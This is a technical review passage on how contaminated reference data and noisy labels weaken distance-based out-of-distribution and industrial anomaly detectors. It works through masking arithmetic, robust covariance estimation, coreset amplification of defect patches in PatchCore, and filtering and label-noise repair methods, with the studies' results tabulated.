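- The variance along the first axis becomes (1 − e)(1 + e²D²) + e(1 − e)²D², where the first term comes from the clean data and the second from the bad. This simplifies to (1 − e)(1 + eD²).
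- The variance along every other axis becomes 1 − e, and no correlations appear.

Dividing the squared deviation by the variance gives the bad vector's new squared distance:

(1 − e)²D² / ( (1 − e)(1 + eD²) ) = (1 − e)D² / (1 + eD²).

As D grows, this approaches (1 − e)/e but never reaches it.

| Share of bad data | New value if D² = 100 | New value if D² = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
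| 0.1% | 90.8 | 499.5 | 999 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 90.0 | 99 |
| 5% | 15.8 | 18.6 | 19 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 8.9 | 9 |

Whether these values count as small depends on the number of entries in each feature vector. If the clean data form a Gaussian cloud and each vector has 50 entries, the average squared distance of an ID input is 50, and 95% of ID inputs fall below 67.5. A bad vector with D² = 100 is clearly an outlier before refitting. After refitting with 1% contamination, it looks like an average ID input, and with 5% it looks far more typical than the average ID input. With 1,024 entries, the average squared distance of an ID input is about 1,024, which is above the limit of 999 for 0.1% contamination. A tight cluster making up 0.1% of the data would then look more typical than the average ID input, no matter how far away it was.

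These numbers assume that all the bad vectors are identical, but the assumption makes little difference. With 5% contamination, if the bad cluster has the same spread as the clean data, its centre ends up at 15.7 instead of 15.8.

Contamination also lowers the scores of inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. With D² = 100 and 5% contamination, the score of an input directly opposite the bad vector across the mean falls from 100 to 19.3. The score of an input in the same direction as the bad vector but twice as far from the mean falls from 400 to 66.7, just below the threshold of 67.5. Both inputs would still be far from every entry by a nearest-neighbour detector's measure.

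*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with outliers in training features, which make the Mahalanobis distance less sensitive in the outliers' direction. The proposed method keeps the training data unchanged and reduces the covariance in the direction of each new input, but only within the directions in which the training data vary little.

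Using a separate mean for each class, as the detector Müller and Hein studied does, changes the result only moderately. Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and all the bad vectors (1% of the data) carry the label of one class. They make up 10% of that class, so they pull its mean further towards them, and their squared distance to it falls from 100 to 42.9, compared with 49.5 with a single mean.

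### Masking, swamping and the breakdown point

Outliers can distort a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it, which statisticians call masking. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates this with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 misses it.

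The formula above explains the 1.79. One value in five is a share of 20%, which limits the squared distance to 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the distance to 2. The usual standard deviation divides by n − 1 instead of n, which lowers the limit to 1.79. The rule would therefore have missed a recording error of any size.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which outliers distort the fit so that good data look anomalous. The effect is slight in the 50-entry example, where 5% contamination raises squared distances at right angles to the bad direction by about 5%. If the builder keeps the threshold at 67.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 7%. Adding entries to a kNN dictionary can't cause swamping at a fixed threshold, because it never increases the distance to the k-th neighbour.

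The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that would have to be replaced with arbitrary values to make the estimate useless. A single value can move the mean any distance, so the mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, which is practically 0% in a large dataset. The standard deviation and the covariance matrix have the same breakdown point. The median has a breakdown point of about 50%. In the example, the median is 6.28 with or without the recording error. The wrong value has a score of 1,277.5 when its distance from the median is measured in units of a similarly robust measure of spread.

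A breakdown point of 0% describes the worst case, and a little contamination doesn't always do serious harm. At 0.1% contamination, the bad vector with D² = 100 still scores 90.8.

### Robust covariance estimates

The classical remedy for masking is to fit only the most consistent part of the data. The best-known method is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which dates from 1984. It looks for the h observations, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which roughly means the most compact cloud. Their mean and covariance, with a correction to the scale, replace the ordinary estimates.

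There are far too many subsets to try them all. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes the usual shortcut. The algorithm starts from a small random subset, computes its mean and covariance, and ranks all the observations by their distance from this fit. It then refits to the h closest observations and repeats. The determinant never rises from one refit to the next, so the process converges, though not always on the best subset. The algorithm therefore tries many random starts and keeps the best result.

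In a dataset of Italian wines with 13 measurements each, ordinary Mahalanobis distances flag none of the wines, while distances based on the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) make seven stand out clearly.

The choice of h trades resistance to contamination against efficiency. If h is about half of n, the breakdown point is close to 50%, the highest possible value for estimates of this kind. But the method then leaves out much of the good data. With ten variables, its variance estimates are only 20.5% as efficient as the ordinary ones, so they need about five times as much data for the same precision. If h is three-quarters of n, efficiency rises to 45.9% and the breakdown point falls to about 25%. A final step that brings back observations close to the robust fit raises efficiency to 82% even when h is half of n.

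Feature vectors from neural networks are difficult to fit because they have so many dimensions. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five observations per dimension, or more than 5,000 for vectors of 1,024 entries. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training pictures per class, which is too few to fit each class separately, but there are enough in total to fit one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Above about 20 dimensions, Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods, such as first reducing the data to a few robustly chosen directions or blending the covariance matrix with a fixed, well-behaved one.

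*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the MCD to neural network feature vectors. The method shortens the vectors by random projection, then fits several classes jointly so that they share part of their covariance structure. One version discards whole observations. Another discards individual entries of a vector, which keeps the rest of an observation when only a few of its numbers are wrong. The paper proves high breakdown points for the joint estimates. This guarantees that contamination can't push the estimates arbitrarily far, but not that the detector will separate ID from OOD inputs well.

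Robust fitting has a problem similar to that of a large k. The MCD leaves out the observations that fit the majority worst, and these may include rare but valid ones.

### ID entries in an OOD dictionary

A detector with an OOD dictionary can make the opposite mistake. The score of Yang and colleagues is

S = cos(k-th closest ID entry) − cos(k′-th closest OOD entry),

where k and k′ are separate settings and a high S means a familiar input. Suppose a frog has a cosine of 0.90 with its k-th ID neighbour and 0.40 with its k′-th OOD neighbour. Its score is 0.50, and with a threshold of 0.20 it passes. If k′ similar frogs get into the OOD dictionary, the second cosine might rise to 0.85. The frog's score drops to 0.05 and the detector flags it, even though the ID dictionary is perfectly clean. Fewer than k′ frogs would only move the comparison to a slightly closer OOD entry, just as fewer than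 k bad entries do in an ID dictionary.

The result is swamping, in which normal inputs look OOD. At a fixed threshold, extra entries in the OOD dictionary can't cause the detector to miss an OOD input, because they can only lower S. But Yang and colleagues' dictionary has a maximum size, and once it is full, every new entry replaces an old one. A wrongly admitted frog image can then also replace an entry that was helping to catch house numbers.

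Lists of negative words have the same weakness, and a single word can sharply lower an in-distribution image's score. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog", and the other words' cosines are too low to affect the score. NegLabel's formula, with a temperature of 0.01, then gives a score of almost 100%. If the negative list also includes "puppy", with a cosine of 0.31, the score falls to 27%.

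### Scattered and clustered contamination

The same number of bad vectors can have very different effects depending on where they lie. Suppose a reference set holds 1,000 vectors in 50 dimensions, and 50 of the vectors are bad, each at a squared distance of 100 from the clean mean. In the clustered case, all 50 are at the same point. In the scattered case, they lie in 50 directions from the clean mean, all at right angles to one another.

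| Detector | 50 scattered bad vectors | 50 clustered bad vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 50 small blind spots | one blind spot |
| kNN with k = 10 | almost no effect | one blind spot |
| Mahalanobis | squared distance falls from 100 to about 95 | squared distance falls from 100 to 15.8 |

With k = 1, scattered contamination is worse than clustered contamination, because every bad entry hides a different kind of anomaly. With k = 10, a scattered bad entry only moves the score from the tenth clean distance to the ninth, but an anomaly near a cluster of 50 bad entries gets a low score because its tenth-nearest neighbor is also in the cluster. *CDF Transform-and-Shift* (2018) similarly notes that kNN detectors searching for anomalies within a dataset can find scattered anomalies but not anomalous clusters.

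For the Mahalanobis detector, the 50 scattered vectors hardly move the mean, and each raises the variance in its own direction only from 0.95 to 1.05. The clustered vectors all add variance in the same direction, raising it to 5.7. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes this effect in a factory, where a group of deformed parts can shift the mean and covariance enough to make the parts' own distances small.

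Random subsampling also affects the two cases differently. If a dictionary keeps a random 10% of its candidates, a lone bad vector has a 90% chance of being dropped, but at least one of 50 identical bad vectors survives 99.5% of the time. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, 2026) averages nearest-neighbour distances over 100 sparse random dictionaries to weaken the influence of stored defects.

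In a patch dictionary, even one defective image can add a cluster of similar entries. A typical defect in MVTec AD touches about 65 patches, and PatchCore averages each patch with its neighbours, so many of the resulting vectors are probably similar. If so, raising k from 1 to 5 would do little to protect against a single stored scratch, unless the coreset had already reduced the scratch's patches to a few entries.

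## How much detection is lost to contamination, and why do compressed dictionaries collect it?

Two studies from August 2026 examined the effects of contamination using factory images. Kalantary and Khoramdel added known numbers of defect patches to a dictionary built from steel images and measured how much detection worsened. Chae and colleagues counted the defect patches in PatchCore's compressed dictionaries and found that compression keeps a disproportionate share of them.

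### 256 defect patches among 51,200

The steel experiment started with eight verified images, which gave a clean dictionary of 51,200 patches. Kalantary and Khoramdel replaced some of these patches with ones that showed defects, kept the dictionary the same size, and measured average precision over the patches of the test images.

| Defect patches in the dictionary | Contamination rate (entries) | Average precision |
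|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1030 |
| 256 | 0.5% | 0.0759 |
| 512 | 1% | 0.0710 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.0667 |
| 2,560 | 5% | 0.0632 |
| 5,120 | 10% | 0.0606 |
| 10,240 | 20% | 0.0587 |

Average precision is low even with the clean dictionary, partly because defective patches are rare, so the relative drop is more informative. When one entry in 200 was bad (256 entries), the detector lost 26% of its average precision. Those 256 entries account for 61% of the total drop in the table, and the next 9,984 account for the rest.

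The likely reason is that bad entries soon start to duplicate each other's effect. Suppose half of all defect patches belong to 50 common kinds and the other half to 5,000 rare kinds, with equal frequencies inside each group, and suppose one stored patch hides every later patch of its kind. Storing 256 random defect patches would then hide about 47% of all defect patches, because they cover nearly all the common kinds. Storing another 256 would raise this only to 52%, and storing a total of 10,240 would raise it to 82%. The curve also has a floor, because a detector that ranks patches at random has an average precision equal to the share of defective patches in the test.

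Losing normal patches probably contributes little. Average precision was slightly higher with four verified images (0.1050) than with eight, although four images supply half as many normal patches.

### Filtering with two trusted images

In a second experiment, Kalantary and Khoramdel combined two verified images with eight unverified ones, balanced across the four defect types in the collection. Their filter, DT20, measures the distance from each unverified patch to the nearest verified patch. It discards the most distant 20%, merges the rest with the verified patches, and uses PatchCore's coreset rule to trim the result to 51,200 entries.

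The filter uses no defect labels. Of the 10,240 patches it discarded, about 3,780 touched a defect, which is 78.1% of all the defective candidates. The other 6,460 or so, nearly two-thirds of the discarded patches, were normal. Filtering reduced contamination among the unverified patches from 9.46% to 2.59%, or to about 2% when the verified patches are included.

The table compares the filter with several controls. The development images are the ones Kalantary and Khoramdel used to design the filter, and the held-out figures are averages over other images.

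| Dictionary | Average precision, development | Average precision, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Two verified images | 0.1020 | 0.0979 |
| Eight verified images | 0.1030 | 0.1406 |
| Two verified, eight unverified | 0.0950 | 0.0919 |
| The same, minus a random 20% of unverified patches | 0.0952 | 0.0921 |
| The same, minus the most distant 20% (DT20) | 0.1084 | 0.1062 |
| The same, minus every patch touching a defect | 0.1072 | 0.0998 |

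Removing a random 20% made almost no difference, so DT20's advantage comes from which patches it removes. On the development images, every dictionary except the one from two verified images had 51,200 entries, so size can't explain the differences there either.

The development figures are weak evidence on their own. Each comes from a single choice of reference images. In a separate study with five such choices, the standard deviation of average precision was 0.011 to 0.017, as large as most of the differences in the column. Kalantary and Khoramdel also chose the 20% cut using the development images, after 5% and 10% had given 0.0987 and 0.1022.

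The held-out results are more convincing. DT20 beat the unfiltered mixture in all five available comparisons, by 0.0055 to 0.0276, averaging 0.0142. But these comparisons cover only two of the five image folds, and one of the six planned runs is missing for both DT20 and the version that used defect labels. DT20 improved the ranking of patches, but a fixed alarm threshold still worked poorly. At that threshold, DT20's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.038 on held-out images, against 0.111 for the unfiltered mixture.

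Eight verified images still did much better than DT20, scoring 0.1406 against 0.1062. The missing run can't explain the gap, because the verified dictionary would have needed a score above 0.31 in that run for the other five to average as low as DT20's. Most of the difference must come from the normal patches rather than leftover defects, since using the labels to remove every defective patch gave only 0.0998 on the same five runs. The normal steel in a defective image may represent defect-free strips less well. A seed of two images also covers little of the normal variation, so the filter discards unfamiliar good steel along with the defects. With four verified images as the seed, DT20 reached 0.1140 on the development images, its best result there.

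The unfiltered mixture did better than expected from the injection experiment. About 7.6% of its patches were defective, and it reached an average precision of 0.0950, whereas injecting defective patches at a rate between 5% and 10% gave roughly 0.06. This may be because eight images contain few distinct defects, so their patches hide fewer kinds of defect than the same number drawn from many images. The 9.46% also includes any patch that touches a defect, even if nearly all of it is ordinary steel. The sharp drop at 0.5% may therefore overstate how much an ordinary batch of unchecked images would reduce average precision.

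### Why farthest-first selection finds the defects

DT20's coreset step kept 95% of the patches it was given, so it had almost nothing to select. PatchCore often keeps 1%. To measure what such a severe selection does, Chae and colleagues define amplification as

share of bad entries in the dictionary / share of bad patches among the candidates.

Amplification is the contaminated share of the dictionary divided by the contaminated share of the candidate patches. A value of 1 means that contaminated patches are selected at the rate at which they occur. For PatchCore on MVTec AD, with 5% of the images defective, 0.42% of the candidate patches were contaminated, compared with 6.9% of the entries in the finished dictionary (2,065 of 29,958), so the amplification was 16.4.

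This follows from PatchCore's selection rule, which repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen. Suppose we keep 100 of 10,000 candidates, of which 9,990 are normal patches within 2 of one another and ten are defects at least 5 from every other patch. Once the rule has chosen one normal patch, every other normal patch is within 2 of a chosen patch, while each remaining defect is at least 5 away. The rule therefore selects all ten defects within its first eleven choices. They make up 0.1% of the candidates but 10% of the dictionary, an amplification of 100. A random choice of 100 would include at least one defect only about one time in ten.

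If the ten defects were identical, the rule would select only one, and the amplification would be 10. How many defects enter the dictionary therefore depends on their variety as well as their number.

Chae and colleagues tested several selection rules on two detectors. One was PatchCore with its usual kind of network. The other used DINOv2 and scored a patch by how badly a weighted average of its five nearest entries reproduces it. With a budget of 1% of the candidates, the first of their three random choices of defective images gave these amplifications:

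| Selection rule | MVTec AD, PatchCore | MVTec AD, DINOv2 | VisA, PatchCore | VisA, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Patches in the densest regions | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Cluster centres | 1.34 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| Farthest-first within each image | 2.73 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 3.42 |
| Farthest-first across all images | 16.41 | 23.83 | 31.17 | 43.57 |

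Averaged over all three choices, the last row ranges from 16 to 41. Farthest-first selection within each image does far less harm because each image gets a fixed number of places, so a defect can displace only patches from its own image. On MVTec AD each image gets about eight places, and an amplification of 2.73 means a typical defect takes roughly two. When patches are selected from all images together, the average defective image contributes nearly eleven defect patches, more than the average image contributes in total.

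Choosing from the densest regions kept defects out almost completely, but it would also leave out the rare normal variation that a coreset is meant to preserve. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for battery electrodes, proposes a compromise, adding a density term to the farthest-first rule to store more of the subtle normal variation in crowded regions that the plain rule misses.

To cover all the candidates as closely as it does, the dictionary must include some defects. In the four settings, 20% to 32% of the contaminated patches were too far from every normal patch for any normal entry to cover. But many of these patches lie close together, so one entry can cover several. Chae and colleagues could prove only that coverage required at least 0.6% to 6.3% of the contaminated entries that the rule selected.

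Amplification falls as the dictionary grows, from between 43 and 97 at a budget of 0.1% to between 4.0 and 7.7 at 10%, but this does not mean that larger dictionaries are safer. At a budget of 10%, an amplification of 7.7 means that the dictionary contains 77% of all the contaminated candidates. For a nearest-neighbour score, the number of different defects in the dictionary matters more than their share of it, and that number grows with the budget.

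### Removing whole images

CleanCon, the filter that Chae and colleagues built to test the effect of this contamination, needs no verified images. It judges every training image by how well other training images explain it:

1. It draws 20 random groups, each with a fifth of the training images.
2. It rebuilds each patch of an image from the five most similar patches in a group, and records the error. It uses only groups that don't include the image, so no patch can match itself.
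3. It takes the median error over the groups, and then averages the highest 0.5% of an image's patch errors, which is about four patches, to score the image.
4. It keeps the half of the images with the lowest scores and passes all their patches to the usual coreset rule.

The median in step 3 gives some protection if a few groups contain a similar defect. The score concentrates on four patches because a small scratch would disappear in an average over all 784. Keeping only half the images is drastic, since with 5% of them defective, the rule discards at least nine normal images for every defective one.

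The dictionary has the same number of entries with and without the filter, so its size can't affect the comparison. Chae and colleagues tested two collections with two detectors and three sets of injected images, which gives 12 comparisons. CleanCon raised pixel-level average precision, averaged over products, in all 12. The table gives these means on a scale of 0 to 100, with the dictionary's contamination rate in brackets. The last column is from a further experiment in which the filter keeps more images.

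| | No filter | Keeping 50% of images | Keeping 80% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, PatchCore | 57.7 (6.5%) | 61.1 (0%) | 62.1 (0.009%) |
| MVTec AD, DINOv2 | 69.3 (9.5%) | 72.6 (0%) | 73.1 (0.010%) |
| VisA, PatchCore | 39.3 (3.7%) | 39.7 (0.003%) | 40.6 (0.046%) |
| VisA, DINOv2 | 47.3 (4.7%) | 51.6 (0.002%) | 53.9 (0.027%) |

CleanCon won only 89 of 162 comparisons on individual products, and only 13 of 36 with PatchCore on VisA. In the averages, large gains on some products outweigh losses on many others.

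### The cleanest dictionary is not the best

Keeping 80% of the images beat keeping 50% in all 12 comparisons, even though the 80% dictionary contained more contamination in 11 of them. In the twelfth, neither dictionary contained any.

The more contaminated dictionary had only about three bad entries among 30,000 for PatchCore on MVTec AD, and about 33 among 71,000 on VisA. Both dictionaries are nearly pure, and both did better than the unfiltered one, so this isn't evidence that contamination is harmless. At 90%, average precision fell again on VisA with both detectors, as contamination rose to about 0.1%. The results show that once a filter has removed nearly all the defects, removing more normal images to catch the last few hurts detection more than it helps.

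The simplest explanation is that a larger set of images offers more normal variation, and two of the results fit it. On MVTec AD, going from 50% to 60% of images improved both detectors while contamination stayed at zero. When Chae and colleagues applied the 50% rule to six products whose training data had no defects to remove, average precision fell by 0.9 points.

But the number of normal images represented in the dictionary is not enough to explain the gain. In another control, the team kept the dictionary the same size but changed the selection so that the share of normal images with at least one patch in it rose by 21 percentage points. Average precision fell by 0.14 points. The choice of normal patches seems to matter more than how many images they come from.

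Small changes in purity also had little effect by themselves. Modifying the coreset rule to replace some of the most suspicious entries reduced contamination from 0.0155% to 0.0093%, while average precision went from 72.85 to 72.81. With 10% of the training images defective, the same change reduced contamination from 0.81% to 0.69%, and average precision rose from 70.42 to 70.57.

No single share of images is right for every dataset either. A rule that adapted the share to the data scored 0.6 points higher than the fixed 50% when 5% of the images were defective, but 2.1 points lower when 10% were. A builder who doesn't know the contamination rate can't tell whether adapting the share would help or hurt.

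A companion study, *What Remains Normal?* (Chae, Wang and Qin, 2026), suggests which normal patches a strict filter might miss. The study used defect masks to select normal patches from images with real defects, added them to the clean candidates for the coreset rule, and tested on other images. With the number of entries unchanged, average precision on MVTec AD rose from 73.3 to 77.0. Adding only the patches within two grid cells of a defect was enough for 95% of the gain.

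Such patches are useful because DINOv2 computes a patch's feature vector partly from the rest of the image, so intact leather beside a cut gets a different vector from the same leather in an undamaged piece. A dictionary built only from undamaged products has no good match for it, and the detector marks the area around the cut as defective too. The patches therefore help locate the defect, but image-level AUROC hardly changed, from 99.76% to 99.71%, because the image contained a defect anyway.

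Visible defects explain at most part of the gain these patches give over the clean dictionary. When Chae and colleagues painted over the defects before computing the vectors, the gain shrank from 15.6 to 11.7 points on leather and from 13.1 to 6.1 on tile.

Farthest-first selection also amplifies these patches. On leather, they made up 0.23% of the candidates and 2.68% of the dictionary, an amplification of 11.7. On tile, the amplification was 4.9. The coreset rule therefore selects useful rare patches by the same mechanism as defects. CleanCon discards whole images, so it loses the normal patches around a defect as well as the defect itself, and keeping 80% of the images may recover some of those normal patches. Neither study tested this link directly. A patch also counts as contaminated if it contains even one defective pixel, so some of the extra contamination at 80% could be patches at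 the edge of a defect that are almost entirely normal.

Chae and colleagues obtained such patches without letting defective images in, by pasting artificial defects into clean images and storing the untouched patches next to them. This raised average precision by 2.2 points on MVTec AD and 1.8 on VisA, again without enlarging the dictionary. When they stored ordinary clean vectors from the same positions instead, the gain disappeared on both collections, so the gain came from the altered surroundings. Jung and colleagues pursue a similar aim by adding the patches of rare products back to a cleaned dictionary.

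### Testing on images that are already in the dictionary

Researchers usually contaminate a dictionary by moving defective images from the test set into the training set, because the standard collections have defects only in the test set. If copies of those images stay in the test set, their defect patches can match identical patches in the dictionary at a distance of zero. The test then partly measures whether the dictionary stored a particular photograph.

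Detection drops sharply when the contaminating images also appear in the test set. Jiang and colleagues added 10% defective images to the training data for MVTec AD. When they excluded those images from the test set, PatchCore's image-level AUROC was 98.4%, less than a point below its result with clean data. When they included them, it was 68.3% overall and 44.1% for hazelnuts, where the detector tended to rank damaged nuts as more normal than undamaged ones.

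Coreset selection makes this worse. When the test set included the injected images, storing a random 1% of the patches gave an AUROC of 89.6%, 1.5 points below the same detector's result on clean data. PatchCore's usual selection lost 30.9 points, but it kept 10% of the patches, so both the selection rule and the larger number of patches made it more likely to store defects.

Including the images can reverse the ranking of detectors. In a later study, Jiang and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the injected copies so that they no longer matched the test images exactly. They compared PatchCore with PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian to the patches at each position in the image, and with CFLOW, which trains a neural network to estimate how likely each patch is.

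| Image-level AUROC, 10% defective images | PatchCore | PaDiM | CFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected images excluded from the test | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Altered copies in the dictionary, originals in the test | 77.8% | 85.0% | 92.7% |

Jiang and colleagues defend the second kind of test as closer to a real production line, where the same defect often recurs. They have a point, because a worn tool can leave nearly the same scratch on hundreds of parts. Defects in MVTec AD look very different from one another, so a test that excludes the injected images can make a contaminated dictionary seem safer than it would be in such a factory. The problem also occurs without injection. For one product in another collection, BTAD, Jiang and colleagues found small scratches in the supposedly clean training images and many similar defects in the test images. Removing suspicious patches and giving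 the remaining doubtful ones less influence raised the AUROC from 87.1% to 93.4%.

But a photograph rotated by up to three degrees still shows the same scratch, and real repetitions of a defect will differ more than that. A better test would store photographs of a recurring defect on some parts and evaluate on photographs of the same defect on other parts. Until such collections exist, excluding the injected images from the evaluation is the sounder default, and including them shows something close to the worst case.

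Chae and colleagues excluded every injected image from the test, so their gains apply to defects that the dictionary has not stored. Kalantary and Khoramdel don't say whether their test included the images that supplied the injected defects. If it did, some of the drop from 0.1030 to 0.0759 comes from defect patches that matched their own stored copies.

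## What if the encoder itself learned from bad data?

A detector can fail even when every entry in its reference dictionary is correct, because the distances depend on the encoder. Suppose a dictionary holds only genuine pictures of frogs and trucks. With a good encoder, a new picture of a frog might lie 0.4 from its fiftieth-nearest neighbour and a picture of a house number 0.9, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them. With an encoder that learned from bad data, both distances might be 0.7. Cleaning the dictionary can't fix this, because it contains no wrong entries.

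### Wrong labels

The broadest evidence comes from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who trained 396 image classifiers and tested 20 detectors on each. They used real labelling errors from three image collections, with error rates of 9%, 17% or 40% for crowd-labelled CIFAR-10, 40% for CIFAR-100 (26% with its classes merged into 20), and 38% for Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites. For each set of real errors, they also made two artificial sets with the same error rate, one with errors spread evenly at random and one that copied how often each class was mistaken for each other class.

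Even at the 9% error rate, the median AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 5%. The table shows AUROC for six of the detectors under real labelling errors, using the best network and training run for each entry. At several layers, GRAM compares the correlations between features with the ranges typical of each class. The energy score is a smoothed maximum of the class scores.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
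|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| kNN | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| SHE | 89.6% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| Top softmax share | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 66.0% |

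The kNN row isolates the encoder's effect. kNN ignores labels and its dictionary held only ID images, so the dictionary was uncontaminated in every test. The detector still lost about seven points on CIFAR-10 at the highest error rate.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that distance-based detectors working on feature vectors cope best with wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, however, much of their advantage was already present with clean labels. At the 40% error rate, Mahalanobis lost 9.3 points and the top softmax score lost 8.9. The difference is much clearer on Clothing1M, where the softmax score lost nearly 12 points and kNN lost none. The largest loss on CIFAR-10 at 40% was 16 points, for a detector that compares an input's class probabilities with each class's average. GRAM also ranked high, but it did well only with a ResNet-18 and often scored below 50% with the other two types of network.

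Random errors generally did more damage than real ones at the same rate, even though classification accuracy was similar. This is likely because people make mistakes on particular classes and ambiguous pictures, so a network can learn to assign low confidence to those and high confidence elsewhere. Random errors have no such pattern, so they lower the network's confidence everywhere.

Correctly labelled references didn't help much either. The Mahalanobis detector did better when it computed its means and covariance from the mislabelled training set than from a smaller, correctly labelled validation set. For SHE, the choice of set made no significant difference. The CIFAR validation set had only 1,000 images, while the training set had 50,000, so this shows that more data can outweigh better labels but doesn't show that labels are irrelevant.

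### Mistakes that look like unfamiliar inputs

Detectors often do worse when the classifier is less accurate, and simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

AUROC = a · C + (1 − a) · W,

where C is the AUROC for correctly classified ID inputs against OOD inputs, and W is the AUROC for misclassified ones. Suppose C is 95% and W is 50%. At 95% accuracy, the overall AUROC is 92.8%. At 60% accuracy it is 77%, although the detector is no worse at either kind of comparison.

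For the top softmax share, W had a median of about 50%, so the detector could not tell the classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar inputs. Four of the 20 detectors, including GRAM and Mahalanobis, had a median W of at least 60%. The other 16, including kNN, had medians of at most 55%. W also had little or no correlation with accuracy, so higher accuracy makes this weakness less visible by reducing the number of mistakes.

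In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven training methods that tolerate wrong labels also restore detection, mainly using the energy score. On CIFAR-100 with 50% random label errors, two of the methods had almost the same accuracy, 75.5% and 75.6%, but their AUROC on far OOD collections was 72.5% and 60.4%. For one method, switching from clean to noisy labels could reduce W from about 71% to about 50% even as the number of mistakes fell.

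Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little. Results with real label errors were also mixed. On Food-101N, a set of food pictures, the most accurate method was also the best at detection. Mao and colleagues partly repaired one of the training methods by generating artificial outliers near the class boundaries and training the network to give them different energy scores. This raised far-OOD AUROC by 2.4 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors, but improved near-OOD detection less consistently.

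### Repairing the features during training

In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) try to repair the feature vectors directly. Their method, NOODLE, combines two changes to training.

NOODLE includes a correction for label errors. The network learns a matrix of the probabilities that an image of one class carries the label of another. If 30% of frog images carry the label "truck", the network can assign a picture entirely to the frog class and still predict a 70:30 split between the two labels. It can then fit the wrong labels without giving frogs features similar to those of trucks. NOODLE can also replace the matrix with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

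The other change rests on the observation that, with clean labels, the feature vectors of K classes cluster around a few shared directions. NOODLE collects the vectors of a training batch as the columns of a matrix H, finds its K main directions Q, and splits H into

H(ID) = QQᵀH and H(rest) = H − H(ID).

It then adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the lengths of the columns of H(rest). This pushes most leftovers towards zero but lets a few unusual images keep large ones. After training, the detector stores the cleaned ID vectors and applies an ordinary kNN or Mahalanobis score.

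These are average FPR95 figures over six OOD collections. The middle column uses the label-error matrix without the second change.

| Training labels | kNN | Label correction and kNN | NOODLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% random errors | 33.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% random errors | 36.4% | 23.9% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random errors | 49.7% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 21.1% | 18.3% | 14.4% |
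| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 32.5% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human errors | 43.2% | 49.5% | 36.5% |

With random errors, label correction seems to provide most of the improvement. The exact share is uncertain because the plain kNN detector used a network trained with a different loss. With human errors at the 40% rate, label correction alone did worse than plain kNN. This may be because a matrix of class confusions can't represent mistakes that depend on the particular picture.

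NOODLE did better than both in every row, but it isn't clearly more resistant to human labeling errors. Its FPR95 rose by 13.5 points between clean CIFAR-10 labels and the worst human labels, compared with 11.4 for kNN. NOODLE was already the better detector with clean labels. Its column also shows the best-performing variants, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

### Unfamiliar objects in the training set

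Wrong labels can also hide OOD images. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. The training set may contain cats labelled "dog", but also lions labelled "cat" and wolves labelled "dog". Relabelling can't fix a lion, because neither class is correct. Their method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and sets aside images that seem to belong to no class.

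Li, Kang and Kim (2025) offer a more general approach in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, which reduces the influence of suspected OOD images without requiring anyone to identify them. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every image starts with a weight of 1.
2. The detector scores the training images and estimates what share of them is OOD.
3. Images with familiar scores keep a weight near 1, and the weights of the most unfamiliar ones move towards 0. Images near the estimated boundary get intermediate weights.
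4. The detector trains again with the new weights, and the process repeats until the estimated share settles.

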